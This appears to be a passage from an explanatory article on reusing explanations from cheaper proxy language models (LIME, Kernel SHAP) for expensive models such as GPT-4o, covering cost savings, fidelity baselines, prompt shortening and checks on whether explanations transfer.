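Checking the interval after every input gives a borderline proxy repeated chances to pass by luck, so the real error rate can be higher than the 99 per cent level suggests. In practice, 98.9 per cent of the proxies the test accepted reached the 90 per cent mark, on average. The test was more likely to reject good proxies than to accept bad ones, and with LIME it accepted only 76 to 80 per cent of the proxies that reached the mark.

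Once a proxy has passed, the method runs a simpler check on each new question. If the proxy and the expensive model give the same answer, the user gets the proxy's explanation. Otherwise, the method computes the explanation from the expensive model. This is sensible because an explanation of why a small model chose "restaurant" can't explain why GPT-4o chose "friend's house".

### Why the savings are smaller on MMLU

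Liu and colleagues report that proxy explanations keep over 90 per cent of the fidelity and save about 88 per cent of the cost. The savings vary considerably between tasks. For LIME explanations of GPT-4o, the procedure made the work cheaper by these factors:

| Task | Average proxy, through a paid service | Best proxy, through a paid service | Best proxy, run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.7 | 10.3 | 14.2 |
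| Natural Questions | 5.7 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

The 88 per cent is close to the average saving in the last column. On MMLU, proxies saved an average of 71 per cent when the researchers counted the price of a paid service.

The factors come from this formula:

cost reduction = C_own / (C_proxy + C_fallback + C_screen)

C_own is the cost of explaining every input with the expensive model. The costs below the line are those of the proxy's explanations, the fallbacks and the initial test. If the models agree on a share a of the inputs, the proxy costs a fraction r as much as the expensive model, and the initial test adds a fraction s of C_own, this becomes:

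cost reduction = 1 / (a × r + (1 − a) + s)

Suppose r is 0.03, which is about the input price of Qwen 2.5 7B divided by that of GPT-4o, and s is 0.02. If the models agree on 95 per cent of inputs, the cost falls to about a tenth of the original. If they agree on 80 per cent, it falls only to about a quarter, and even a free proxy with no initial test could only reduce it to a fifth.

The gap between film reviews and MMLU is probably due to disagreement between the small and large models. A small model can usually tell whether a review is positive, but it will more often miss an exam question that GPT-4o gets right. Even with a proxy running locally, the cost on MMLU was still 18 per cent of the original, compared with 7 per cent on film reviews. If the researchers ran the initial test once for the whole of MMLU, that test accounts for at most about 4 of the 18 percentage points, so most of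 the rest must have come from fallbacks.

The procedure doesn't save money for someone who wants to explain a single answer, because the initial test can require 50 explanations from the expensive model. With the invented prices above and 80 per cent agreement, a test on 25 inputs would pay for itself after about 32 further questions, and a test on 50 inputs after about 64.

### What 90 per cent of the fidelity means

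A constant guess can also score well on this measure of fidelity. If 900 of 1,000 altered questions keep their original answer, a surrogate that always predicts that answer scores 90 per cent. The paper's appendix describes its tables as fidelity scores for pairs of models and doesn't mention a constant-guess baseline.

The film-review results do allow a rough estimate of how well a constant guess would do. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, seems to have given the same verdict on almost every altered sentence. Its LIME surrogates predicted its own answers 99 per cent of the time but GPT-4o mini's only 13 per cent of the time, and its Kernel SHAP surrogates had almost exactly the same scores. There are only two possible verdicts, so always guessing the opposite one would have been right for GPT-4o mini about 87 per cent of the time. The same calculation works for other models:

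| Model being explained | Constant guess (inferred) | LIME explanation from Qwen 2.5 7B | Model's own LIME explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 89% | not compared here |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 87% | not compared here |

For GPT-4o, the proxy's explanation beats the constant guess by about 16 percentage points, so it does contain information about which words matter. For GPT-4o mini, it is no better than the guess. A fairer measure would subtract the constant guess first:

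share of the gain kept = (q_proxy − q_constant) / (q_own − q_constant)

By this measure, the 7B model's explanations keep 84 per cent of the gain for Qwen 2.5 72B and 62 per cent for Qwen 2.5 14B. On the original measure, both figures round to at least 96 per cent. With Kernel SHAP, a constant guess would have about 96 per cent of the fidelity of the 14B model's own explanations, which is above the 90 per cent that a proxy needs.

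The problem may also exaggerate the benefit of checking that both models give the same answer. In high school chemistry, LIME explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B predicted 59 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to altered questions. When Liu and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two models agreed, this rose to 73 per cent. But the figure would also have risen if each surrogate had mostly repeated its own model's original answer. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the two models relied on the same words, though the check is still worthwhile.

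The results also differed by subject. On questions where the models agreed, the 7B model's explanations had about 93 per cent of the fidelity of Qwen 2.5 72B's own explanations in psychology, but only about 86 per cent in chemistry. A proxy that passes the test for MMLU as a whole could therefore fail it in one subject.

### Using proxies to shorten and clean up prompts

An experiment on shortening prompts gives better evidence that explanations can transfer, because a constant guess cannot show which parts of a prompt matter. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o prompts with worked examples and used Kernel SHAP to rank the examples by importance. They then removed the least important examples while GPT-4o kept at least 90 per cent of its original performance. A higher percentage removed means a more useful ranking. They repeated this 15 times for each dataset, with different examples and questions.

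| Dataset | Random removal | Proxy's ranking | GPT-4o's own ranking | Share of the gain over random kept by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 58.8% | 70.1% | 75.5% | 68% |
| PIQA | 54.3% | 64.5% | 69.2% | 68% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.3% | 35.5% | 37.2% | 86% |
| MMLU computer science | 35.6% | 43.0% | 50.2% | 51% |

The researchers calculate that, over all eight tasks, the proxy did 91.7 per cent as well as GPT-4o's own explanations, while random removal did 76 per cent as well. The proxy therefore kept about two thirds of those explanations' improvement over random removal, which is useful at a fraction of the price. Its rankings also did better on every task than two tools for compressing prompts, AttnComp and LLMLingua.

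The researchers also added harmful examples to prompts and then removed every example with a negative score. On PIQA, GPT-4o then reached 90.7 per cent accuracy when they used the proxy's scores and 91.5 per cent when they used GPT-4o's own, compared with 79.6 per cent when they removed examples at random.

Both tasks may be unusually favourable to proxies, because a clear worked example probably helps most models and a misleading one probably harms most. A proxy can find such examples even if it relies on different parts of a question than GPT-4o does.

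### Models can agree on answers and differ on reasons

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares the attribution scores of models that make the same predictions. It makes 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models across 24 datasets, with model types including decision trees, linear models and neural networks. In 35.4 per cent of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' scores was below 0.5. Agreement was usually good between models of the same type and much lower between models of different types. In one example, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions for one and age for the other.

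This is consistent with the earlier point that a black-box method must give two models the same explanation if their outputs are always the same. The models in the study matched only in their final labels on the data. Their probabilities could differ, and so could their answers to the altered inputs that explanation methods use. For example, a linear model can't represent interactions, while a tree can. Thackshanaramana argues that more data won't remove this kind of disagreement if the process behind the data contains interactions.

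The result doesn't apply directly to language models, most of which are transformers. It does show why agreement on the original question is a weak test. Suppose a second, cheaper model behaves exactly like the simplest surrogate for the Mia question, with a probability of 0.80 for "friend's house" if she has no money and 0.10 otherwise. Here are its scores next to those of the original model (all invented):

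| | Original model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the full question | friend's house | friend's house |
| Leave-one-out scores for h, e, m | 0, 0, 0.70 | 0, 0, 0.70 |
| Equal-weight LIME scores for h, e, m | 0.125, 0.125, 0.525 | 0, 0, 0.70 |
| Original model's answers that the LIME surrogate predicts | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

In the last row, a predicted probability above 0.5 counts as "friend's house". By this measure, the cheaper model's explanation has 100 per cent of the fidelity of the original model's own, even though it leaves out hunger. The two models give different answers only when the wording is "Mia had no money."

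### Training a model to explain itself or another model

An alternative to borrowing a proxy's explanation is to train one model to predict how another will react to changes in its input. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns to predict its own reactions better than a different model's. They added hints such as "Hint: The answer is B" to MMLU questions and recorded the model's answers with and without them. They then trained a copy of that model and, separately, a different model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be.

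| Model being explained | Copy of the same model, trained | Other model, trained | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

The figures give the share of predictions that were entirely right. For Qwen, the "other model" is Llama, and vice versa. The two rows aren't directly comparable because the researchers worded the hint differently for each model, so that it would change a good share of that model's answers but not all of them.

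Both models predicted their own reactions better, although the advantage was much smaller for Llama. Training each model on records of the other's behaviour did not fully remove the difference. This is evidence against assuming that one model's reactions to its input can stand in for another's.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage at least partly to a model's access to its own internal workings. A simpler mechanism could also contribute. To predict what Qwen will answer without the hint, a copy of Qwen can answer the question itself, while Llama has to predict where Qwen's answer would differ from its own. That would help a model predict its own answers without giving it much information about how it reached them.

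The untrained results suggest that asking a model directly about a hint's effect can be unreliable. Untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time, although the researchers had aimed for the hint to matter in about half the questions. Training fixed most of this, but it requires many recorded examples and a model that the user can train. To learn the effect of one hint on one answer, it is easier to remove the hint and ask again.

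In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Its close relative Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did no better. For explanations based on outputs, the results from Liu and colleagues don't clearly support choosing a proxy from the same family as the expensive model, though this experiment might suggest doing so. On chemistry questions where the models agreed, LIME explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B predicted 77 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, and those from Llama 3.1 8B predicted 74 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

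### When to reuse an explanation, and how to check it

Reusing explanations is reasonable for a large set of similar questions if the two models usually agree and an occasional mistake does little harm. Shortening a prompt is a good example, because the user can measure afterwards whether the expensive model still performs well. Reusing explanations is a poor choice for explaining a decision about one person. If a model gives different legal advice because of someone's name, a proxy without that bias will not reveal it, and the two models may well give the same answer in that person's case.

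A proxy is safest as a way of finding explanations that the expensive model then confirms. An open model is well suited to this because it returns probabilities even if the expensive service doesn't. For a question with six phrases, the procedure could be:

1. Ask both models the full question, and stop if their answers differ.
2. Run all 64 subsets of the phrases on the proxy, and choose the smallest group that seems to determine the answer.
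3. On the expensive model, test the question without that group and with only that group.
4. Have someone write a fluent edit that reverses the facts in the group, and test that too.
5. Do the same three tests with a random group of the same size.

This takes seven wordings on the expensive model, including the full question. At 100 replies each and the price used earlier, they cost about $7, compared with $64 for all 64 subsets. In the Mia example, keeping only "had no money" would show that the cheaper model's explanation is incomplete, but deleting it would not, because both models then stop answering that she went to the friend's house.

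To check a new pair of models, someone could repeat this on 50 questions from the intended task. If the proxy's choices were no better than random, its group of phrases would have the larger effect in about 25 of them, with a standard error of 3.5. A count of 32 or more would be good evidence that the proxy finds phrases that matter to the expensive model. The check is worth repeating whenever the provider updates the model, and separately for subjects as different as chemistry and psychology.

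The two studies of language models that bear most directly on transfer did not test answers given after reasoning. Liu and colleagues used 12 models, none of which is a reasoning model, and Li and colleagues asked for a single letter and recorded the most likely next token. Liu and colleagues expect small and large models to diverge more on tasks that need extreme reasoning, such as complex symbolic logic. The fallback would catch cases where the models' answers differ, at a higher cost, but not cases where both models reach the same answer in different ways.

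For a model that can switch its reasoning off, the version without reasoning is an obvious proxy to try because it takes less compute. The checks above would still work, with the reasoning version scored from repeated replies. If the same edits affected the two versions differently, only tests with reasoning switched on could explain an answer the user received from the reasoning version.
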